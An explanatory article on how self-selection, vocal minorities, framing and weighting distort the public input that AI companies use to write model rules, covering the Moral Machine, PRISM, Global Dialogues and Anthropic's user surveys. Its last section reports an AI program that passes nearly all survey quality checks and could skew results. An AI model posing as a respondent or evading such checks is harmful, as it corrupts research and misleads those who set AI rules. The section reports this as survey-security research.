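# Selection effects in online deliberation used to source values for AI systems

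## How public input becomes a model's rules, and how selection distorts it

Companies that build AI models write rules for how those models should behave. Some of these companies, and some academic researchers, have asked the public to help decide the rules. Most of this happens online, where people answer a survey, vote on short statements from strangers, or talk in small groups over video. A few hundred or a few thousand people then stand in for a country, or for the world. Selection effects are the ways the outcome depends on who takes part and which of their opinions make it into the final text. The organisers' choice of questions can also change the result, as can showing participants how others voted.

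### What a written rule does to a model

In AI development, a constitution is a written list of principles for training a model or judging its behaviour. The term comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, though its current constitution is closer to a long essay than a list. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its public document on model behaviour the Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A survey result such as "the chatbot should refuse X" presumably fits more easily into OpenAI's rules than into Anthropic's description of character. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its model development from 2027 onward (Revell,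 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

A principle in such a document affects a model only once someone trains the model on it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less, and the principle guides which answers to favour. In an example from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. One possible answer supplies the plan, while another begins by asking the user to consider the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI's principle is to assume good intentions, so the first answer complies and the second doesn't. In training, a grader can compare two such answers and pick the one that better fits the principle. Over many prompts, these choices shift the model's behaviour, including on questions that weren't in the training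 data. The grader can be a person. In Constitutional AI, the method with which Anthropic began training Claude in 2023, it is a language model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) adds that Claude now uses the constitution to write practice conversations as well as to rank possible responses.

OpenAI gives every policy in the Spec an authority level that determines how binding it is. Users and developers cannot override a hard rule, but either can change a default, so the same survey result could become a firm prohibition or a starting point that any user can switch off. OpenAI also lists several reasons why its deployed models do not fully follow the Spec: training lags behind changes to the text, no training run covers every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answer for an unintended reason and then fail in a new situation.

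In late 2026 companies consult the public voluntarily, and they keep the final decision. The clearest published link from answers to rules is in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec and made some changes where the two disagreed. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained an experimental model on rules from about 1,000 Americans (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). However, Askell and colleagues credit Claude's current constitution to named staff, several Claude models and other contributors. Meta's forums have gathered 1,500 people from six countries, and Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, DoorDash and PayPal signed up for a joint forum on AI agents. Siu reports both in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) but names no deployed model that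 changed as a result.

### Where people and opinions drop out

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to know whether its chatbot should refuse every question about medicine doses. Its target population, the people whose views it wants to represent, is all adults in one country. People or opinions can drop out at seven points in the process that turns those adults' views into a rule.

| Stage | What drops out | Distortion that acts here |
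| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation | Adults outside the mailing list, survey panel or user base | – |
| Acceptance | People who ignore or decline the invitation | Self-selection |
| Speaking or voting | The views of participants who stay quiet or stop early | Vocal minorities |
| What participants see | Options and statements that never appear on the screen | Framing, visible votes |
| Moderation | Statements that staff delete as duplicate, offensive or off-topic | – |
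| Aggregation | Statements that score below a cut-off | – |
| Adoption | Results that the company decides not to use | – |

Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, so participants may differ from those who stay away, even when turnout is large. In March 2026 Anthropic published the findings of a study in which nearly 81,000 people accepted an open invitation to say what they want from AI and what they fear about it, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. All of them were already Claude users, so the study left out everyone else from the start, and the users who answered were probably less indifferent to AI than those who declined.

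A vocal minority is a small share of participants who supply a large share of the statements, votes or talk. The problem arises after recruitment, so organisers can draw a representative sample of the country and still collect mostly the opinions of the most active participants.

Framing is the effect that the wording of a question, the options on offer and the background material have on the answers. "Should the chatbot refuse to give risky medical advice?" and "Should the chatbot refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol a child can take?" could both introduce the same strict rule, but they would probably get different percentages in favour. Framing can begin earlier than the table suggests. An invitation that mentions "AI safety" will attract different people from one that mentions "AI and your health", so framing can also cause self-selection.

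Some platforms show participants running totals or earlier opinions before they answer. These visible votes allow social influence, which is a change in a person's answer caused by seeing other people's answers. The order of arrival then matters, because later participants see the votes of the first participants, who saw none.

The remaining stages depend on the organisers' judgement, and reasonable organisers will judge differently. For example, Huang and colleagues removed a proposal that the AI report illegal activity, reasoning that a change of principles cannot give a model the means to do so. The public is usually no longer involved at the adoption stage. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. Adopted rules can also be removed later. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values and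 retired much of the old guidance on style, a revision it presents in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz objected that "love humanity" and "be curious" had been dropped along with that guidance. A rule that came from a public vote would have no special protection against being removed in the same way.

### The arithmetic of self-selection

Survey statisticians have a short formula for the damage that self-selection does to an average. Give each person in the population a number *p*, the chance that this person takes part, and a number *y*, this person's answer: 1 for supporting the strict rule on doses, 0 for opposing it. For a reasonably large sample,

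bias of the sample average = covariance of *p* and *y* ÷ average of *p*

The covariance is the average of *p* × *y* minus the average of *p* times the average of *y*. It is positive when supporters are more likely than opponents to take part, negative when they are less likely, and zero when participation is unrelated to the answer. Each person's chance of appearing in the sample is proportional to *p*, so the sample average is the average of *p* × *y* divided by the average of *p*. Subtracting the true average of *y* gives the formula above.

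Suppose half the population favours the strict rule, and supporters respond to the invitation at a rate of 10% and opponents at 5%. The average chance of taking part is 0.075. The average of *p* × *y* is 0.05, because supporters contribute 0.10 each and opponents contribute nothing. The covariance is 0.05 − (0.075 × 0.5) = 0.0125, and dividing by 0.075 gives a bias of 0.167. The sample therefore shows 67% support for a rule on which the population is evenly split. A direct count gives the same result, since sending 10,000 invitations to each group brings in 1,000 supporters and 500 opponents, making supporters two thirds of the sample.

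The formula does not include sample size. With 1,500 participants, the usual margin of error is about plus or minus 2.4 percentage points, so the company would be fairly confident in reporting support of between 64% and 69%. Sending a thousand times as many invitations would shrink the margin almost to zero but leave the 17-point bias unchanged.

The bias depends on how far the response rates differ relative to their average. If supporters responded at 95% and opponents at 90%, the gap would still be five points and the covariance would still be 0.0125, but the bias would fall to 1.4 points. A low response rate allows a large bias but doesn't guarantee one. If both sides responded at 2%, the sample would be right on average. The covariance also differs by question, so the same 1,500 people can be badly unrepresentative on medicine doses but representative on whether the chatbot should tell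 jokes.

Quotas for age and gender do not necessarily help. Suppose every age and gender group is evenly split on a proposal, but supporters in each group respond at twice the rate of opponents. A sample that matches the census on age and gender will still show 67% support. Weighting, which counts some respondents more than others, has the same problem whenever the measured traits do not explain who responds.

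The formula also covers vocal minorities if *p* is redefined as the expected number of statements a person contributes, counting people who don't participate as zero. If each supporter in the sample writes three statements and each opponent writes one, supporters produce 3,000 of the 3,500 statements, or 86%. The country is evenly divided, but supporters outnumber opponents two to one in the sample and write six times as many statements, even though no one has acted in bad faith.

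Framing and visible votes change *y* itself. If a slanted briefing persuades 50 of the 500 opponents to switch, support rises from 67% to 70%, and better recruitment would not prevent this.

### Three standards for calling a sample distorted

All of these figures measure error against the share of the population that supports the rule today, but there are serious arguments for using other standards.

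The philosophical case for asking the public draws heavily on Gabriel (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's point that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value, and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not convince everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reject it. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. One route is to look for principles that already have wide agreement, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A third is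 to consult the public directly, through voting and discussion. Gabriel sees the particular merit of this route as legitimacy, because people have actually endorsed the rules, which goes beyond showing that the rules are justified.

Gabriel acknowledges that the argument leaves open who should take part, asking whether individuals or states should be represented and how they should vote. Voting on the voting method threatens a regress. Huang and colleagues cite Gabriel and defend their process as one potential approach to fairness because every participant has an equal ability to express views and vote. That equality is worth having, but it extends only to the people who took part. In the invented survey on medicine doses, each of the 1,500 participants had one vote, and the result was still 17 points off.

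Judging whether a deliberation is fair to people who did not take part requires a standard, and at least three are in use. The simplest is the population's present opinion. It treats everyone alike, and organisers can in principle check their results against it with a good random survey. But Gabriel gives reasons not to rely on it alone. People's stated preferences and ethical beliefs shift with how a choice is described, so there may be no single present opinion to measure. Past societies also accepted serious injustices, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

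An alternative is the opinion the population would hold after learning the facts and hearing one another's reasons. This fits Gabriel's hope for principles that people endorse on reflection and continue to endorse after seeing them in practice. But nobody can observe that opinion. Organisers can observe only what one sample thinks after one set of briefings, which the organisers themselves wrote or commissioned.

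The third standard gives priority to the people a rule affects most. Huang and colleagues argue that people who suffer a disproportionate share of a technology's harms are well placed to recognise them. But someone has to decide who counts as affected and how much extra say they get, and people in the majority may fairly ask why their votes should count for less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions efforts to take principles from representative samples of society or from the communities most affected, but these two approaches reflect a real disagreement about whose views should have priority.

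The medicine-dose example shows how these standards can conflict. Suppose that 50% of the public supports the strict rule today, that support would fall to 35% after a weekend of evidence and discussion, and that it is 20% among people who look after a chronically ill relative, who make up one adult in twenty. An accurate random survey finds 50%. That matches present opinion exactly, but it overstates support after reflection by 15 points and gives carers 5% of the say on a rule that mainly affects them. A random sample that spends the weekend deliberating arrives at 35%, but a defender of present opinion would say that the group no longer resembles the public. An open call that spreads through carers' forums might find 25%. A pollster would reject that sample as self-selected, yet its result is the closest of the three to the views of those most affected.

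Self-selection remains even under the carers' standard, because the formula applies within their group too. The carers with the heaviest duties probably have the most at stake in a quick answer about a dose, but they have the least time to fill in a survey.

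## The Moral Machine: an open web game and its forced choices

The Moral Machine is a web game in which players decide whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail. A team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened it to anyone in June 2016, so the sample was entirely self-selected. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

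### The game and its players

Each dilemma shows two pictures of the same accident. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group of characters. In the other, it swerves and kills a different group. Each group has one to five characters of 20 possible types, such as girls, male doctors, homeless people and cats. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer and cannot answer that both groups matter equally.

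A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 contrast characters by gender, age, fitness, social status, species or number, with two dilemmas for each contrast. The software also varies whether the car must swerve to save a group, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Because so much changes at once, a single choice reveals little about any one trait. Awad and colleagues therefore calculated how much more often players spared characters with a trait than those with its opposite, averaging over the rest of the scene. The difference for age was 0.49, which means players spared the young over the old about three times in four. The other two strongest preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Players also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less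 strongly.

According to Awad and Dsouza in *Inside the Moral Machine*, the designers modelled the site on personality quizzes and built it to encourage sharing. The site crashed half an hour after launch. In October 2016 it reached the front page of Reddit twice, and later waves of players came from YouTubers who filmed themselves playing, Japanese Twitter and the Russian social network VK. None of these channels reaches a cross-section of adults. People who found the premise silly or repellent presumably closed the page, so opinions about the dilemmas probably affected who stayed.

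After each session, players could compare their priorities with the average of all previous players, so those who kept playing had seen how others voted. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only first completed sessions, and every preference kept its direction and rank. This also reduces the concern that a minority of heavy players skewed the results.

About 586,000 people between 15 and 75, roughly a quarter of all players, answered an optional survey about themselves. Of these respondents, 27% were female, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. They had chosen both to play and to answer the survey, and nobody knows the age or sex of the other players.

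### Checks against population data

Awad and colleagues compared their American survey-takers with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and found that young people and men were overrepresented. After they weighted the survey-takers to match the government figures on gender, age, income and education, every preference kept its direction and rank except the one between passengers and pedestrians, the second weakest of the nine. They also split the survey-takers by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and found no subgroup that reversed a preference.

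This is decent evidence that a surplus of young men did not produce the main findings. But the weighting did not account for interest in driverless cars, which probably affected who played. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is arguably close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" interested in such cars, and they warn policymakers against treating the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

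The researchers also found the differences between countries reassuring. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its players' choices differed too, with a correlation of 0.49. But this pattern could appear even if the players were unrepresentative. If the game attracts the same sort of person everywhere, each country's score shifts in the same direction and the ranking of countries stays the same. The correlation therefore supports comparisons between countries better than it supports claims about what people in any one country want. Some national samples were also small, with the number of respondents ranging from 101 to 448,125 across the 130 countries compared.

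### Turning players into voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 players of the game to build a decision rule for machines. They argued that machines can make ethical decisions even though philosophers disagree about the right principles, because software can combine people's opinions instead. The project was an early attempt to source values for AI from an open crowd.

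The method starts by describing each outcome as a list of 23 numbers, *x*, which records how many characters of each type are involved, whether they are passengers, whether they are crossing legally, and so on. Each player gets a matching list of weights, *β*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up gives that player's score for the outcome, *β·x*. The model assumes that a player chooses outcome *x* over outcome *z* with probability

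Φ(*β·x* − *β·z*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that turns equal scores into a probability of 50% and a large lead into a probability near 100%. Software finds the weights that make the player's actual choices most likely. Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged the weights of all 1.3 million players into a single list. In an emergency, the car would score each available outcome with the average weights and pick the highest. If the average weight for sparing an adult were 0.5 and for sparing a child 0.8 (invented figures), the car would save two adults, who score 1.0, rather than one child.

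The choice of voting rule hardly matters in Noothigattu and colleagues' model, although different rules often produce different winners. They proved that the model's highest-scoring outcome wins or ties under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" tested whether the single averaged list of weights picked the same winner as a vote among the separate player models. The winners matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how closely the averaged model reproduces the votes of 1.3 million player models. Agreement with the public was not measured, nor was agreement with the players themselves, whose models each estimated 23 weights from about 14 choices.

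The paper lists players' lack of information as a limitation but argues that much of the resulting noise cancels out in the averaging. That is reasonable for careless clicks, which are as likely to err one way as the other, but averaging does not remove the bias from self-selection. The other limitations listed are the small number of choices per player and the choice of features. The list does not mention the make-up of the crowd. Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a different application, in which a few dozen people with a direct stake in the outcome helped set a Pittsburgh food charity's rule for allocating donations. They were the charity's donors, recipients, volunteers and employees.

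Researchers disagree about whether the game's data should be used to make decisions. Awad and Dsouza wrote that they were not prescribing its use to train real cars, yet both co-wrote the voting paper. LaCroix, in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), contrasts the experiment's supposedly descriptive purpose with the voting paper's proposal to automate decisions. The proposal reserves the vote for cases in which every technical solution has failed and the law does not settle the choice.

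### How much a million volunteers are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how large a random sample would have to be to match the accuracy of a self-selected one. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, starts from an identity that rewrites the self-selection bias as a product of three terms:

error = *r* × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that takes part, *r* is the correlation between taking part and the answer, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the answer across the population. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of about *σ* ÷ √*n*. Setting the two errors equal, squaring both sides and cancelling *σ* gives the effective sample size:

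n_eff = *f* ÷ ((1 − *f*) × *r*²)

If one million of 250 million adults play, *f* is 0.004. If *r* is 0.01, the effective sample size is 0.004 ÷ (0.996 × 0.0001), or about 40. On a question that splits the population evenly, the million players' result would be off by about 8 percentage points, although the usual margin of error would be only about a tenth of a point.

When so few people take part, a correlation of 0.01 can mean a large difference in behaviour. In this example, about 4.6 in every thousand supporters play, compared with 3.4 in every thousand opponents, so supporters are over a third more likely to take part. A second million players with the same lopsided turnout would leave the effective sample size at about 40, because *r* would rise to 0.014 and offset the increase in *f*.

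Using survey data on support for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election, Meng calculated that answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size.

Nobody knows *r* for the Moral Machine, because nobody has put the same 13-dilemma game to a random sample of the world. The strongest preferences could probably hold up even if the sample were considerably biased. If the public were evenly split on sparing the young, people who favour the young would have to be about three times as likely to play as people who don't to produce the game's result. A much smaller imbalance could create or erase the preference between passengers and pedestrians.

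### Allowing people to treat lives equally

Even a perfectly representative sample would have had only two options in each dilemma. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested the effect of adding a third. They recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an opt-in panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed attention checks. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the questions. One version forced a choice, for instance between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other added the option of treating both groups' lives equally.

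When forced to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when that option was available. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and the elderly equally. Equality was the most popular answer to all eight questions except whether to save more people or fewer.

Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so self-selection cannot explain the gap between the two versions' results. The forced version also gave results close to the Moral Machine's, although its participants were far more balanced than the game's players. This offers some reassurance about the game's sample, at least for these two countries, and suggests that the missing option distorted the results more than the skewed sample did.

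In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that the wording made the third option more attractive, because only the first two mentioned killing. They pointed out that the third could equally be described as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%, for ignoring fitness 88.8% and for ignoring social status 84.7%, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues note that support for equal treatment fell by between 16 and 27 points on half the questions. Some of that drop may be due to differences between the participants, since the second study used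 a different panel.

The reply also argued that players could express indifference to age by ignoring it and deciding on other grounds, and it presented unpublished data from the game. After their 13 choices, 585,531 players had adjusted sliders to show how much each trait should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The most common setting for gender, fitness and social status was equal treatment, although the same players had favoured high-status characters in their forced choices. They still clearly favoured the young on the age slider. But each slider started at a position estimated from the player's forced choices, which may have anchored the answer.

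Both methods therefore point to equal treatment on gender, fitness and status. Their results differ on age, and neither method's data settle the question. A rule built on the forced choices would give weight to all four characteristics.

### A benchmark for language models

Researchers now use the game's results to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave thousands of generated dilemmas to 75 model configurations and measured how far each configuration's nine preferences were from the players' averages. A tenfold increase in model size cut the distance by about 21%. Takemoto acknowledges that most players were from Western countries and that the score measures agreement with this group rather than with a universal standard, but does not list self-selection or the missing equality option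 among the paper's limitations. The omission matters because a model that ignored age and gender, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, would score worse for doing so.

In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a conservative, and compared the answers with those of the matching group of players. They report that the survey-takers were mostly male and under 30 but do not correct for it. Comparing matching groups helps a little, since a surplus of men cannot distort the average for women, but that average still covers only women who chose to play. The study also counts refusals as invalid answers. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, gave a valid answer only 7% of the time as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person, so its results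 for those personas come only from the few dilemmas it did not refuse.

Some uses of the data are less exposed to the skew. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) adapts the dilemmas to robots that must decide whom to help first, keeping the forced choice between two people or groups. It tests whether models reproduce the ranking of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico on each preference. A bias common to all four countries would not change that ranking.

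Other researchers select again from the original players. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screens out bots and keeps only players with 100 to 500 responses. The average player made about 17 decisions, so this leaves only unusually heavy players, who completed the equivalent of at least nearly eight sessions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) instead treats each country as a single voter, which stops the countries with the most players from dominating but does not correct for who played within each country.

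Researchers have also begun to study the forced choice. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports two very small experiments, one with two options per dilemma and another that added compromises and ways of reframing the problem. Together they had 31 participants, 24 of them women.

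## PRISM and Global Dialogues: paid panels and worldwide samples

The Moral Machine accepted anyone who chose to take part. Researchers who want more control over their sample often use an opt-in panel, a survey company's pool of people who have signed up to answer questions, usually for pay. New members tell the company their age, gender, country and so on. A researcher can then request, for example, a sample of 300 Americans that matches the census on a few of these traits, and the company offers the study to suitable members until every quota is full. People therefore select themselves twice, first when they join the panel and again when they accept a particular study.

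A gender quota would have prevented the Moral Machine's shortage of women, but quotas can only select from people who have joined the panel. People without internet access cannot join, and people who do not read the survey's language cannot answer. Others could join but never would, and they are the hardest to correct for because the researcher has no answers from anyone like them. Telephone surveys reach some of these people, including those who are offline, although people can still refuse to take part. The United Nations Development Programme ran its survey mostly by phone, in some cases dialling random numbers, and interviewed about 1,000 people per country, according to its *2025 AI Survey Methodology*.

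### Who took part in PRISM

PRISM is a dataset that links people's ratings of chatbots to detailed profiles of the raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. Participants first filled in a survey, where they wrote their core principles for an AI model. Then 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. The participant typed an opening message, up to four models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

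In the survey, most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether it should reflect their own values, which had an average score of 54 with answers spread widely on both sides. Who is in the sample therefore probably matters little for a rule about accuracy, but much more for a rule about values.

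PRISM's headline figure of 75 countries refers to where participants were born; they lived in only 38. Outside Britain and the United States, Prolific's members are concentrated in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues ran country-specific studies with quotas to even out the regions, but the panel had too few members in some regions for this to balance the sample. Only 60 of the 1,500 participants came from Asia, where more than half of the world's people live, and five were Hindu. About 59% had a university degree. Everyone had to speak English, and OpenAI's later collective alignment survey also required participants to read English.

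Prolific offered samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity only for Britain and the United States. These samples were still somewhat skewed, and after partly correcting them Kirk and colleagues had 243 British and 230 American participants.

The models' ranking changed with the group rating them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked second overall but four places lower among Americans. A small Llama 2 model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 from the whole sample, the ratings from a group that size were barely enough to separate the top ten models, and the Asian group had fewer than 100 people.

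### Choosing a model for other people

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group's ratings decide which model everybody gets. Ideally they would have trained a new model on each group's feedback. They approximated this by letting each group choose among the existing 21:

1. Draw a group to put "in the seat of power". Four versions drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the census-matched American sample. Three others drew 100 people from only the men, only the white participants or only those aged 45 and over.
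2. Average the group's ratings of each model and select the model with the highest average.
3. Give that model to a population, such as all Americans in the sample or only the non-white ones, and calculate how highly that population had rated it.
4. Repeat with many random draws, which gives a range of outcomes for each way of choosing the group.

PRISM compares two ranges using first-order stochastic dominance. One way of sampling dominates another if, for every possible score, it is no more likely to give the population that score or a lower one.

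Smaller groups more often picked a model that the population rated poorly. A group of 100 men made a worse choice for Americans as a whole than 100 people drawn from the full sample, and choices made by a single demographic group tended to hurt the people outside it.

Groups of 100 white people did better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100, yet they left non-white people worse off. A company that judged its sampling only by average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the all-white panel. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose white people are three quarters of the population and rate model A at 72 and model B at 68, while everyone else rates A at 62 and B at 70. Across the population, A averages 69.5 and B 68.5. In a white group, A leads by about four points, so the group will usually choose it. In a representative group, A leads by only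 about one point, which the noise in 100 people's ratings can easily reverse, so the group picks B more often. The white group is therefore more likely to choose A, which has the higher overall average but which non-white people like less.

No model came close to satisfying everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model beside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they had picked at random.

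Kirk and colleagues caution that their samples are too small to be representative on traits they did not measure, so some differences between groups may be noise. Groups also talked about different things, and a group may have favoured a model for being good at its topics rather than for its values. The British sample gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. Everyone in the experiment was a Prolific member, so it can measure the harm from drawing the wrong members of a panel but not the harm from relying on a panel at all.

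### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that worked with Anthropic on its publicly written constitution, runs Global Dialogues, a repeated worldwide survey about AI. Prolific says it recruits the participants in more than 70 countries, and it fills quotas meant to mirror the world's population. The questions appear in seven languages, and participants answer on Remesh, a platform for large group discussions.

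*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) reports that the first seven rounds of Global Dialogues each had 971 to 1,280 participants from roughly 55 to 65 countries. The seven rounds had 7,522 participants in total. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, instead reports over 10,000 participants in six dialogues that year. The two totals may count different things, but the review does not explain its figure.

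The review calls Global Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. Hadfield, who works at the same organisation, developed a way to check such claims. The Global Representativeness Index compares each group's share of the sample, *p*, with its share of the world's population, *q*:

GRI = 1 − ½ × (sum of |*p* − *q*| over all groups)

If 60% of people lived in Asia but only 40% of the sample did, the sum would be 0.2 for Asia plus 0.2 for everywhere else, and the index would be 0.8. The missing 0.2 is the share of participants the organisers would have to replace with people from other groups to match the world's population.

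| Traits compared | Average index, seven rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

The last row divides the world into 2,699 groups, so even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 people could score only 0.79. Global Dialogues scores about 43% of that maximum. The World Values Survey, a long-running academic project that uses random sampling, scores lower, at 0.20, because it covers fewer countries.

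Weighting can correct some of the mismatch, but it makes the result less precise because a few people from underrepresented groups count many times over. Hadfield calculates that an average round of 1,075 people has an effective sample size of about 189 after weighting by country, gender and age, which widens the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 7. Weighting by country and urban or rural home reduces the effective sample to about 96, because so few rural people take part. The World Values Survey, with about 57,600 people per wave, has an effective sample of 5,695 after weighting.

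These effective sample sizes are calculated more leniently than Meng's in the Moral Machine example. Meng's calculation includes the bias from self-selection, while Hadfield's includes only the precision lost to weighting and assumes that a 30-year-old Kenyan woman on Prolific answers like other Kenyan women her age. Hadfield acknowledges that this assumption may not hold.

The shortage of rural participants affects at least one answer. In the sixth round, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf, 53% of urban participants used AI daily but only 38% of rural ones did, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. An unweighted total will therefore overstate how familiar people worldwide are with AI. About eight in ten participants wanted agents to ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, a majority large enough to hold even if the sample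 is considerably skewed.

The same article reports that 38% of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, and that this share has held steady in every round. The 2025 review gives 58%. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 20 points between rounds of about 1,000 people. Different wording or a different way of counting the answers might explain it, but neither publication gives the reason. Anyone basing a rule on the figure would need to check the raw data.

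The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and the British and American AI safety institutes used the 2025 results to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. The sixth round also informed the joint industry forum on AI agents. OpenAI's *Democratizing AI* describes a public challenge in which over 400 registrants from more than 30 countries worked with the data. For 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project planned to expand in poorer countries and to question the same people repeatedly. These uses are mostly advisory, and the review names no model rule that changed because of a Global Dialogues result.

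### Asking a company's own users

AI companies can also question people through their own products, which costs little and reaches enormous numbers of users but nobody else.

Anthropic (2025) first tested an interviewing program built on Claude with a panel of 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms, and warned that these participants might be more positive about AI, or more experienced with it, than the general workforce. For its study of nearly 81,000 users, the company then showed a pop-up invitation in Claude for one week to users who had joined at least two weeks earlier, and said it would use the answers to improve its models. People who had tried Claude and given up on it would rarely have seen the invitation.

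The interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covered 159 countries and 70 languages, far more languages than any panel study here. But nearly half the participants were in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 were in sub-Saharan Africa. Overall, 67% of participants viewed AI positively, as did at least 60% in every country. Anthropic notes that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears, which may have led people to dwell on the positive.

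A later Anthropic survey helps estimate how much the missing non-users matter. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov, a polling company that has also recruited participants for Meta, to question 51,993 Americans from its online panel. Among people who did not use AI, 70% worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. The national figure was 64%, so a survey of only daily work users would have understated the worry by ten points. Opinions on government involvement in AI differed much less. The heaviest users, the roughly 6% who used AI daily both at work and at home, supported it at 74%, compared with 71% of the public.

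The YouGov survey covers only Americans who are online, but Anthropic weighted the results to match all residents aged 16 and over, so people with internet access stand in for people without it. The weights use state, age, gender, education and ethnicity but not AI use. If the panel contains too many AI users, the true share of people worried about jobs is probably higher than 64%.

Studies that follow users over time also lose participants. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined about 2,000 Claude users. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that 2,192 users answered in March and that the company followed up with 624 of them (28%) in September.

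### AI programs that answer surveys

Everything so far assumes that a person gave each answer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI program that completes surveys on its own and found that it passed 99.8% of standard quality checks. The checks included logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", tasks meant to expose machines that perform too well. Westwood also warned that someone could easily set up such programs to push a survey's results in a chosen direction.

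In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a survey is much easier than staying in a panel undetected. A fake member must build a believable history while the company checks devices and looks for suspicious patterns across many surveys, and Westwood did not test this. Rothschild and colleagues also criticize Westwood for withholding the program's code, which prevents others from checking the result. The objection about panels is a good one, although one co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

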